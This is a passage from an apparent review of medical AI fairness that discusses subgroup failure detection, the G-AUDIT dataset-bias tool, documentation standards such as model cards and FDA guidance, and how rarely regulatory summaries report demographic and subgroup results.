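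All these scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work for a developer. The researchers knew the right answer and counted whichever group matched it best. A developer would have to recognize the important group among several and then check it on new data, since an automatic search can also produce false alarms. *GH-ESD* (2025) includes such a check for programs that locate objects in pictures. It proposes explanations for the errors and then tests them statistically.

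An automatic search is also limited to the cases in the test data, as *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out. If the test data for the kidney-injury program included no women, grouping its errors could not reveal that it worked badly for them.

### Equipment and image quality

Some groups on which a model fails are unrelated to patients' characteristics. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* describes an X-ray model that based its predictions partly on the type of equipment used. Results broken down by age, sex and race might not reveal this shortcut, which resembles one that models seem to have learned when Compton and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospitals.

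Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, searched for failures of this kind by measuring the balance of coarse patterns and fine detail in each image, which depends on such things as sharpness, electronic noise and the scanner. They trained models on Stanford X-rays, tested them on four collections, and grouped the test images by this balance. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. Visible differences between the images and patient demographics did not readily explain the variation.

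AUC was often much lower on the most unusual images than on the rest, but in some tests it was higher. An unusual image is therefore a reason to check the model's answer but doesn't prove it wrong. Halimi and colleagues also argue that searches based on a network's own features can miss these failures, because training makes the network ignore small differences in image quality.

### The Johns Hopkins and FDA tool

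Developers can also check a dataset for problems before they train a model on it. In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported the publication of G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built for this purpose. G-AUDIT looks for shortcuts that a model could learn from the data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion, so a model could learn to associate the ruler or the camera with cancer.

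*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, which gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much knowing attribute A reduces uncertainty about diagnosis Y, calculated as the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y | A) and adjusted for the number of categories. Detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or record. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

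The researchers tested the tool on three datasets. In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the most likely shortcuts were the year of collection and the image's original height and width, which can indicate the camera or clinic it came from. Models could still detect these attributes after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
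| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers estimated how much harm a shortcut could do by adding an artificial mark to the images and linking it to the diagnosis about as strongly as the real attributes were. When they tested the models on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because the mark was always easy to detect and always misleading in the test.

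For the second dataset, models had to check 5,201 passages from medical notes for stigmatizing language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty gave more information about the answer than the patient's race or sex did. The third dataset recorded whether 34,386 intensive care patients died. Its easily detected attributes included ventilator use and a missing temperature reading. An earlier version of the method, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible marks that researchers had planted in medical images.

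G-AUDIT can check only attributes that somebody recorded. The test on skin images did not include rulers as an attribute, and it left out every image with a missing value. The tool also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sign of disease, so an expert has to review the results. Age, for example, may help predict a diagnosis because older people are at higher risk.

A low score can also be misleading, because utility does not measure whether a group has enough cases. Suppose a collection has 50 patients with dark skin and 9,950 with light skin, and cancer is equally common in both groups. Skin color would have a utility of zero, even if a model trained on the collection performed badly on dark skin. G-AUDIT therefore cannot replace testing the finished model on each group.

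### Missing records, inferred traits and privacy

The records needed to test a model on a group often do not exist. The Boston collection included race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack this information. The results by race therefore come from unusually sick patients and may not apply to people who only visited the emergency department. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding hidden subgroups when these records are missing. It also notes that training methods designed to protect the worst-off group usually assume that developers already know the groups.

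Developers could try to infer the missing traits. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes research in which models easily predicted patients' self-reported race from medical images, even images too degraded for experts to recognize. But small errors in the inferred traits can hide much of a large gap. In the fictional screening program described earlier, sensitivity was 92% for the 950 cases in group A and 60% for the 50 cases in group B. A developer who guessed each person's group with 95% accuracy would label about 48 people from each group as B. The program's apparent sensitivity for B would then be about 76%, and the measured gap would be about half the true one.

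Inferring race also creates a record of information that the patient may have chosen not to give. Asking patients directly is more accurate, but some will decline, and those who answer may differ from those who do not.

Privacy rules can prevent outsiders from repeating a test. Johns Hopkins could not share the medical notes used to test G-AUDIT because they contained information that could identify patients. Even a table of results can reveal a patient's diagnosis. If a hospital reports that its model missed the disease in the only Native American woman over 80 in the test, people who know her may learn that she has it. Hospitals can prevent this by withholding results for very small groups, but then buyers cannot tell whether the model was tested on those groups.

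## What a complete record should disclose

A buyer can learn what a search for failure groups found only if the developers publish the results and describe the people they tested the model on. Since 2018, researchers, regulators and industry groups have written several standards for such records. The standards reflect what experts believe a record should contain, and none is based on a trial showing that a particular entry protects patients.

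### The main standards

The original model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under "factors", Mitchell and colleagues want developers to list everything likely to affect accuracy, including groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and conditions such as poor light. Developers then list the factors they tested and explain why they left out any others.

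If developers cannot describe the training data fully, the card should at least give the distribution of groups and any other details that would help a reader judge what biases the model may have learned. Neither example card in the original paper meets this minimum. The training entry for the smile detector names only a public collection of celebrity photographs. The entry for the toxic-comment program lists some sources of its proprietary data, such as Wikipedia, and explains the labels, but gives no figures for any group.

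A datasheet describes a dataset through seven sets of questions on its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The Model Facts label is much shorter. The sample label for a sepsis program gives the hospital and period the training data came from, and its results table includes rows for tests that nobody had yet run.

More than 350 people from 58 countries helped write the STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024). Of the 29 recommendations, 18 concern documenting a health dataset and 11 concern using one. TRIPOD+AI (2024) updates an older medical checklist for journal articles about prediction models. Its 27 items suit a full article rather than a single page.

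The MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) sets out principles that the UK regulator agreed on with its US and Canadian counterparts. The principles encourage manufacturers to disclose known biases and failure modes, and to identify populations that the training or clinical data do not represent well.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends what a device's labeling should contain and includes an example model card. The card is optional, and the FDA warns manufacturers not to treat it as a template. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Finalizing it had been on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

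The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national regulators. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, dated April 2026, lists the information that users of a device may need. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that includes hospitals and technology companies, introduced its own model card in late 2024. The card groups results under usefulness, fairness and safety. For each measure, developers give the result, explain how to interpret it and describe the test data.

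| Standard | Training population | Subgroup results | Groups with little or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model card | Full description if possible; otherwise the distribution of groups | For single traits and combinations, with intervals where possible | Name any relevant group missing from the test |
| Datasheet | Subpopulations and their shares | None, since it describes data | Explain missing information |
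| Model Facts | Place and period | Results for each type of test | Warnings |
| STANDING Together | Groups present and how people recorded them | Developers who use the data should test groups at risk | Explain why groups are missing |
| TRIPOD+AI | Patient characteristics, outcomes and missing data | For key subgroups, with intervals | Discuss under limitations |
| 2024 principles | Describe the training and test data | Known biases | Identify poorly represented populations |
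| FDA draft | Source, sites, size and demographics | By patient traits, site and equipment, with intervals | List known gaps |
| IMDRF draft | Not listed separately | Listed | Tell users, and add safeguards |
| Coalition for Health AI card | Description of the development data | Fairness measures | Known biases and uses to avoid |

The regulators' close agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because their documents are not independent. The FDA helped write the 2024 principles, its example card repeats parts of them almost word for word, and the IMDRF draft cites them.

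### Sources, sites, dates and exclusions

A record should name the hospitals that supplied the data and give the dates the data cover, separately for training and testing. The FDA recommends testing on data from sites not used in development, and suggests that three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It also asks manufacturers to identify each site uniquely.

A summary can easily leave the sources of its data unclear, as the FDA's own completed example does. The example describes a fictional program that screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training data come from hospital networks A and B, and the test data come from hospital sites A to E, but a reader cannot tell whether A and B are the same hospitals in both lists.

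Exclusions matter because nobody has tested the model on the people left out. The test of the Disease X program excluded patients with pacemakers, but the program's stated use covers patients over 22, with no exception for those with pacemakers. The card mentions pacemakers only in a list of exclusion criteria, where a busy doctor is unlikely to look.

The rules for including patients can also make a program look more useful than it would be in practice. The Disease X test included only people who had had a heart ultrasound, and doctors presumably ordered many of those scans because they suspected a problem. One in five of these patients had the disease, and about 55% of the program's alarms were correct. If only 5% of the people screened had the disease, about 21% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

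### Counts by group and outcome

Developers should count people instead of images or visits, and give the number in each group with and without the disease. A training set could include 5,000 women of whom only 40 had the disease. TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting the number of participants with the outcome as well as the total.

A record that reports counts by group also needs to define the groups. The FDA notes that a hospital and a manufacturer may both record "sex" when one means sex at birth and the other means the sex patients report. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that race and gender labels be self-reported or clearly identified as assigned by someone else.

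Artificial data can inflate the number of patients a dataset appears to include. Developers sometimes rotate or brighten existing images to make new ones, or generate artificial records of patients with rare diseases. IMDRF warns that such data may not reflect the complexity of real patients, and suggests that developers tag the data when they create it. A complete record should exclude artificial data from its count of people, because 500 images made from 50 patients represent only 50 patients.

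Developers should report how many patients have no recorded age or ethnicity and how well the model works for them, since they may differ from other patients. The test of the Disease X program excluded patients whose age or race was missing, and the summary does not give their number. Its table of racial groups therefore adds up to 100% even though it omits these patients.

### The origin of the labels

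The most serious faults in Epic's first sepsis model and the health-needs algorithm came from the outcomes their developers chose to predict. A record should therefore define the outcome precisely and explain how the developers decided who had it.

If clinicians made that decision, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw and how often they disagreed. It also asks how the developers handled unclear cases. When the outcome requires subjective judgment, TRIPOD+AI also recommends reporting the assessors' demographic characteristics.

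The record should also give the share of each group that had the confirming test, because these details might not reveal that doctors had tested one group less often than another. If 80% of men but only 60% of women had a scan, more of the women recorded as healthy may have been ill.

### Subgroup results and untested groups

The FDA draft recommends results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. If a hospital can choose between alarm thresholds, the manufacturer should give subgroup results for each threshold. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a second test set of people likely to be harder for the model. For a program meant for a workplace, this set might include children and elderly people, even if few would normally be there.

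A complete record should give a confidence interval for every result. The Disease X summary reports a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3% of the 25,000 people in the test. If a fifth of these patients had the disease, as in the whole test group, there would be only about 15 cases, and the interval would run from roughly 59% to 95%. The FDA tells manufacturers to include intervals but leaves them blank in this table because the example is fictional. The summary also gives no results by sex, although half the patients were women.

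Developers should list untested groups separately from groups with too few cases for a useful result. If manufacturers cannot reasonably achieve adequate representation, IMDRF wants them to tell users how this might affect performance. It also recommends safeguards, such as an additional test on local patients.

### Known failures and what to do about them

When a record warns of a limitation, it should also tell users what to do about it. The Disease X card says that only 10% of the people in its data were under 40, so the program's performance for them may not be "fully characterized". This does not tell a doctor with a 35-year-old patient whether to trust the result, repeat the test or order a scan.

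The warning may also concern the wrong group. In the summary, sensitivity was 84.9% for patients under 40 and 82.1% for those over 79, the lowest figure for any age group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the card mentions only the younger patients. Whoever wrote the warning seems to have looked at each group's share of the data instead of its results.

The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk, such as poor performance in a subpopulation, may not adequately control it. A manufacturer may have to improve the model or restrict its use instead.

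### Version and review date

Accuracy figures apply only to the version and alarm threshold that the developers tested, so a record should identify both. It should also specify when the next accuracy check is due. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 sets of ethical guidelines with three documentation formats, including model cards. Several guidelines called for continuing accuracy checks, but of the three formats, only IBM's FactSheets covered them.

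The checks should cover subgroups too. The Disease X program recalculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital if the result is outside the expected range. A problem in a small group could easily go unnoticed in an overall figure. In the screening program described earlier, 50 of the 1,000 cases were in group B. If sensitivity in B fell from 60% to 40%, overall sensitivity would fall by only one percentage point. IMDRF recommends setting performance indicators for relevant subgroups as well as for the whole population.

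### Records for vehicles

The makers of automated vehicles describe the conditions a system is built for, called its operational design domain. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and traffic. For example, a system might be designed only for motorways in daylight and dry weather. A statement of a medical device's intended patients, compatible scanners and place of use serves much the same purpose.

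An operational design domain sets limits on use, but it does not establish that the training data cover everything within those limits. AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, addresses this. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). Engineers start with what the whole vehicle must do safely, work out what the machine-learning component must achieve, and then write requirements for its data under four headings:

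- **Relevance:** the data match what the system will encounter, for example images from a camera mounted where the car's own camera will be.
- **Completeness:** the data cover the full range of conditions, such as different lighting, distances and pedestrians.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are correct, so that each box drawn around a pedestrian contains the whole person.
- **Balance:** each important kind of case appears often enough.

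The engineers must justify these requirements, check the data against them and explain any shortfall. They also need separate data to verify the finished model. They then cite all this evidence in their argument that the component is safe.

An argument of this kind is more demanding than filling in a card, because developers have to decide what data they need before describing what they have. But its completeness depends on which conditions they think of. A team could cover day, night, rain and fog without considering reflective clothing, which made two of the three cars in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's tests less likely to slow down. The argument is also much too long for a buyer to use in place of a card.

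### A weak and a strong entry

The table below gives two possible records for the fictional screening program. The details beyond its earlier results are invented for this example.

| Entry | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and dates | Large, diverse dataset from several hospitals | Training: Northside and Riverside hospitals, 2019 to 2022. Test: Lakeside hospital, 2023. |
| Exclusions | Adults only | Under-18s, pregnant patients, and 300 people with unreadable images (240 in A, 60 in B). |
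| Training counts | 5% of patients from group B | A: 38,000 people, 3,800 with the disease. B: 2,000 people, 200 with the disease. |
| Test counts | 10,000 patients | A: 9,500 people, 950 with the disease. B: 500 people, 50 with the disease. |
| Missing demographics | No entry | Another 600 test patients had no recorded group. The program detected 48 of their 60 cases (80%, interval 68% to 88%). |
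| Labels | Expert-confirmed diagnoses | A scan within 12 months confirmed each case. Patients without a scan count as healthy: 20% of A and 40% of B. Some may have been ill. |
| Results | Sensitivity 90.4% | Sensitivity: A 92% (90% to 94%), B 60% (46% to 72%). Specificity: A 90% (89% to 91%), B 90% (87% to 92%). |
| Untested groups | No entry | Pregnant patients and under-18s. Too few cases to report: women over 75 in group B. |
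| Known failures | Accuracy may vary in some populations. Use clinical judgment. | Misses about two in five cases in group B. Do not use a negative result to rule out the disease in B; order a scan. |
| Version and review | Version 2 | Version 2.1, alarm threshold 0.30, March 2026. Review by March 2027 or after any change of scanner. |

Everything in the weak record is true, but a hospital could not use it to predict that the program would miss so many cases in group B. The strong record would still fit on one page, and it gives the hospital enough information to question whether the program is worth using for group B. Of the 500 people from B in the test, the program cleared 425. If all of those 425 needed a scan anyway, the program would save very little work.

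The strong record does not explain why the program does worse in B. The training counts suggest a shortage of data, but B also had a higher proportion of unreadable images, which points to a measurement problem. The hospital can protect its patients without knowing the cause, but the developers need to know it before deciding how to fix the program.

### Why composition and results belong together

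A description of the training population cannot replace subgroup results. A group's small share of the training data does not always lead to a high error rate for that group, as Chen and colleagues found with Hispanic patients in intensive care. Equal shares do not guarantee equal accuracy either, because a model can still perform better on the group that is easier to learn.

Test results can be just as misleading when the record omits the composition of the test group. Suppose another program has a sensitivity of 90% in both groups. In B, it detected 45 of 50 cases. Of those 50 patients, 45 were seriously ill in hospital, and the program detected 44 of them. The other five had early disease, and it detected one. A clinic that screens apparently healthy people would mostly see early cases, so the program might miss most of the disease in B. The buyer could foresee this only if the record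 gave the severity of the test cases.

A complete record should disclose how many patients from each group were in the training data, because no developer can test a model on every group. A buyer with patients from an untested group must decide whether to pay for a local test, and the risk is probably lower if the training data included thousands of similar patients than if it included none. When a model performs poorly for a group, the training counts also help developers decide whether to collect more cases or look for another cause.

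### Length and layers

A card that included every useful item would be too long for many of its readers. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a card be one or two pages long. Puhlfürß and colleagues identified 43 ethical requirements relevant to model documentation. They also observed that developers accept a simple format more easily, but that it may leave out important details. The completed card in the FDA draft is about three pages long, even though its tables of demographics and subgroup results are elsewhere in the summary.

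A model card can be layered, with a short summary that links to more detailed information. In *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety*, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues (2025) argue that cards for health AI need these detailed layers, as well as user testing and a connection to regulation. The FDA also favors digital cards with expandable sections.

Different readers need the layers at different times. A procurement committee can spend an hour comparing the training population with its own patients, but a doctor may have only a few seconds. The MHRA suggests showing a targeted warning at a high-risk step or when a particular input appears. For example, the screening program could display its instruction to order a scan whenever it clears a patient from group B, as long as the hospital has recorded the patient's group.

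Developers may place unfavorable results several clicks below the favorable ones. In the Disease X example, someone who read only the card would see overall sensitivities of 84% in the test data and 87% in the development data, but no subgroup results. A sensible rule would be for the top layer to include anything that should change what a user does, including warnings about any group for which the program is unreliable or untested. The full tables and other details that explain or support those warnings can go underneath.

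### Small groups and privacy

Some of the most useful figures cover so few people that publishing them could identify a patient. Data owners often set a minimum size for the counts that can be published. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, for example, generally does not allow researchers to publish counts of 1 to 10 people from its records. The STANDING Together recommendations allow dataset creators to withhold details that would put people at risk of being identified.

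Withholding one figure may not be enough to hide it. If a card reports 50 cases in group B and 45 among everyone in B except women over 75, a reader can subtract to find the five cases among those women. Developers have to withhold a second figure or merge some categories to prevent this.

Mitchell and colleagues mention differential privacy, a set of methods that usually add random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise distorts figures for small groups much more than for large ones. Changing the number of detected cases by two would alter sensitivity by 0.2 percentage points in a group with 950 cases and by 40 points in a group with five.

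For very small groups, an exact figure would be too uncertain to be useful. Developers can instead report "fewer than 11 cases" and state that this is too few to judge the model's accuracy. This protects patients and lets buyers know they may need to test the model locally. Developers can also give regulators and hospitals more detailed figures in confidence, although the public then has to trust how those institutions interpret them.

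### Models that others will adapt

A single card is inadequate when one organization builds a model and another changes it. This is common with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values the model learned, called weights, so that anyone can download and retrain it. A hospital that retrains such a model often cannot find out whose data the original developers used, and those developers cannot know which patients the hospital will add.

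*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Almost all had a model card, but the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested for this or under what conditions the model failed. How much a card covered depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity.

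The researchers measured coverage partly by counting safety-related words, a crude method because a card can include the word "bias" without useful information about it. Their survey covered general-purpose models, so it does not show how well developers of medical models document them. But vague warnings are no more useful to a hospital than to any other organization adapting a model.

Many models also learn partly from the outputs of other models. Developers may use an older model to generate training examples or to judge the new model's answers. Chae and colleagues point out that cards rarely disclose these influences in a standard way. If a hospital's program learned from text that an older model produced, a description of the hospital's own patients would leave out the people whose data shaped that older model.

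One proposal is a safety card that traces a model's ancestry, explains where its safety training came from and reports specific tests. The proposal also includes clearer usage policies and licenses that enforce them, because a card's statement that a model is not for a certain use may have no legal force. Widely used licenses such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights to use and modify a model, which can conflict with such restrictions.

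An adapted model's origins are worth recording, but they cannot show how well it works. Alloula and colleagues found that how scarce a group was in the pretraining data did not reliably predict how much it would gain from extra data during fine-tuning. The organization that adapts a model therefore needs to publish new subgroup results as well as pass on the original model card.

Regulators face the same gap. The FDA draft asks device manufacturers to identify the data used to train any pretrained model they use, which may be impossible if the model's developer keeps that data secret. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the discussion paper asks for views on device master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give confidential information directly to the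 FDA, which can then consult it when reviewing another company's product.

Such a file could give the regulator, but not the hospital, information about a training population that the device manufacturer never sees. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that manufacturers would still have to demonstrate the safety and effectiveness of their devices themselves.

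## What published documentation discloses in practice

The documents that companies and regulators publish about medical AI seldom contain what the standards ask for. Most summaries of AI devices on the US market do not report the race or ethnicity of the people the devices were tested on, and most give no separate results for any subgroup. Estimates of the share of summaries that describe these people range from under 5% to over 40%, mainly because reviewers counted different things in documents from different years.

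### How researchers count missing information

The FDA keeps a public list of authorized devices that use AI. For most of them, it also publishes a summary of the device and the evidence for it. Nearly all of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers can often do this without a new clinical study.

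Researchers review the summaries by agreeing on a list of items and recording whether each summary includes them. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, did this for 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Three of the researchers defined the items, six people extracted the data, and the team discussed any disagreements.

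In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) used a program to search 1,105 summaries for words such as "fairness" and "bias". Seven researchers then judged whether each passage it found contained real evidence or only a passing mention. They also checked summaries in which the program had found nothing, since a table of results by sex may contain neither word.

Copying figures by hand introduces mistakes. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, tabulated 168 devices from 2024. Their table lists the participants in a test of DermaSensor, a device for assessing skin cancer risk, as 97.1% white, 7% Black and 8.9% Asian. These add up to 113%, so at least one figure is probably wrong. An error like this hardly affects a count of how many summaries mention race,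 but it could mislead someone looking up that device.

Recording each item only as present or absent also hides how useful the information is. The same table gives racial figures for TRAQinform IQ, which assesses how cancers respond to treatment, although the race of 72.8% of the participants was unknown. It also reports that 100% of the participants in the test of Clarius OB AI, a program for measuring fetuses on ultrasound, were women.

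### Summaries of US devices

Lin and colleagues report that 31 of the 691 summaries, or 4.5%, gave participants' demographic characteristics. They sorted all 31 by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so the 4.5% seems to cover only summaries that gave race or ethnicity. Another review of almost the same set of devices found, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, that 3.6% of summaries gave race or ethnicity but 22.1% gave some kind of demographic information.

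The definition matters just as much in the 2024 figures. Almarie and colleagues found participants' sex in 73 of 168 summaries (43.5%), race or ethnicity in 26 (15.5%), and at least one of these in 77 (45.8%). Their abstract nevertheless gives 15.5% as the share with demographic data. That is the right figure to compare with the 4.5% from Lin and colleagues, and using 43.5% instead would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

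The number of women in a test does not show how well the device worked for them. Lin and colleagues found separate results for at least one kind of subgroup in 60 summaries (8.7%). Of these, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, and one by skin tone.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices listed by August 2024. It gives higher figures, but only for the 505 devices with a reported clinical study. Of these, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. It is also unclear whether a summary had to give the device's accuracy for each sex to be counted, or only the numbers of men and women.

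Salih and colleagues excluded 586 of 1,105 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence. Of the remaining summaries, 25.0% had evidence about fairness, such as subgroup results or steps to reduce bias. Counting the excluded summaries would lower that share to about 12%. Fairness was one of six principles the researchers looked for, which also included testing at several sites and explaining the device's output. They reported that 24.7% of summaries had no evidence on any of the six, but counting the excluded summaries would raise that share to about 65%.

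Many summaries lack basic facts about the test. Of the 691 that Lin and colleagues read, 46.7% gave the number of participants, 18.4% the number of sites and 24.0% the device's sensitivity. Some of these gaps are harmless, because the FDA's list includes whole CT scanners and software for sharpening images or planning surgery, for which sensitivity is not a natural measure. A missing figure matters much more for a program that looks for cancer, but the overall percentages combine both kinds of product.

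### Documents in Japan and Europe

In Japan, a package insert is the main source of product information for clinicians. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the inserts for all 20 AI radiology products that Japan had approved by the end of 2024. None gave complete demographics, defined as age, sex, and nationality, ethnicity or race. A looser definition would have changed little, because sixteen inserts gave no demographic information at all and none gave the patients' sex. The only entry for age was "fetus", for a program that examines fetal hearts.

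Even one detail can be useful. The insert for a Siemens lung program showed that its test cases came from the United States, which would give a Japanese hospital a reason to test the program locally. Three inserts gave results by scanner manufacturer, which US reviews rarely count. However, the insert for another lung program described a test on only 36 cases.

Most of these reviews cover test populations rather than training populations. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined public documentation of training data for 14 radiology products available in Europe. Five products had information on where the training data came from, three on when developers collected it, and two on the equipment used. Transparency scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. Figures from 14 products are only a rough guide to the European market, but they suggest that companies disclose even less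 about training populations than about test populations.

European buyers have no official list of AI devices like the FDA's. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* identified 26 products for analyzing tissue slides in Europe and Britain, but could not find some manufacturers and devices in public databases. Fewer than half the products had a peer-reviewed study of their clinical accuracy.

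### Journal articles and clinical trials

A buyer who finds no patient demographics in an FDA summary should search journal articles, which report them far more often. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of those studies, 392 (72%) gave the number of patients by sex, age group, or race or ethnicity.

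The articles are much less helpful on accuracy. Only 77 (14%) reported both the number of patients in a subgroup and the product's results for that subgroup, and these covered 52 of the 252 products. Nine articles reported results by race or ethnicity. Of the 67 articles with results by age, 27 omitted the number of patients in each age group, so a reader could not judge how reliable the results were.

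Fuller reporting would not make up for small tests. Walston and colleagues estimated that measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points requires at least 139 people of each sex with the disease. Of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis programs, 14 probably had too few. Publishing separate results for men and women would still be worthwhile, because researchers could combine them across studies, but no product has enough studies for this yet.

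An AI device can be accurate without improving patients' health. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had trials that measured outcomes important to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. The search could have missed trials that were unregistered or used a different product name. Even so, a hospital can rarely find direct evidence that a device helps its patients, let alone those in a particular subgroup.

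### Whether reporting is improving

The main figures on demographics and subgroups are not directly comparable:

| Review | Documents | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US devices, 1995 to 2023 | Demographics, apparently race or ethnicity | 4.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Same devices | Results for any subgroup | 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 US devices with a clinical study, to August 2024 | Information on sex subgroups | 28.7% |
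| Almarie and colleagues | 168 US devices, 2024 | Sex | 43.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | Same devices | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| Salih and colleagues | 519 US summaries, 2021 to 2025 | Evidence on fairness | 25.0% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese package inserts | Age, sex, and nationality, ethnicity or race | 0% |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 journal articles | Number of patients in any subgroup | 72% |
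| Walston and colleagues | Same articles | Number of patients and results for the same subgroup | 14% |

FDA summaries are getting better on these points, according to comparisons that each use the same definition over time. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results in 2.5% of summaries from before 2021 and 19.3% of those from 2021 onward. Race or ethnicity appeared in about 25 summaries from 1995 to 2023 (estimated from the 3.6% figure) and in 26 from 2024 alone. Among the summaries that Salih and colleagues included, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

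The improvement began around 2021, when US, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles for medical AI. The principles may have encouraged manufacturers to report more, but none of the reviews can separate their effect from that of other changes, such as growing public concern about bias.

Summaries have become more informative in some respects but not in others. Salih and colleagues found no clear change over time in the share of summaries with evidence on at least three of their six principles, and evidence on how clinicians use the devices became less common. Lin and colleagues found that the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% before 2021 to 13.4% afterward. Another team scored 1,012 summaries on 17 kinds of information and found an average score of only 3.3, though summaries from after the 2021 principles scored about 0.9 points higher than earlier ones.

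Journal articles show no clear progress in reporting subgroup results. Walston and colleagues estimated that the odds of an article including them rose by 4% a year, but the 95% interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, which does not rule out a worthwhile improvement. In research on AI for eye disease, *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 46% of articles from 2020 and 35% of those from 2023 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, but the share varied widely in between.

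Reporting of demographics and subgroup results in US device summaries is improving, but from a very low level. In 2024, more than four in five summaries still did not give participants' race or ethnicity.

### What a missing entry can mean

The FDA receives more information than it publishes, so a manufacturer may have submitted full results by age, sex and race that do not appear in the public summary. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Salih and colleagues note that when evidence is missing, the company may not have done the work or may not have reported it publicly.

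Unpublished evidence cannot explain every gap in the public documents. For 218 of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues reviewed, the manufacturers stated that they had not carried out a clinical performance study. They may have run other tests, for example on stored images, but they had no subgroup results from a clinical study to withhold. For another 180 devices, the public documents did not make clear whether such a study existed.

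A missing entry also does not show that a device is biased. The reviewers read documents rather than testing products, so they could not check whether poorly documented devices are less accurate for particular groups. Some of these devices may work equally well for everyone, while a device with a detailed summary may work badly for women. The counts measure how much an outsider can check, so a low count is a reason to ask for evidence rather than assume bias.

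In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that summaries may contain plenty of technical and procedural detail yet offer little help in judging fairness. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but it is consistent with the work of Salih and colleagues, who found evidence of robustness, such as whether a device gives the same result on repeat tests, more than twice as often as evidence on fairness.

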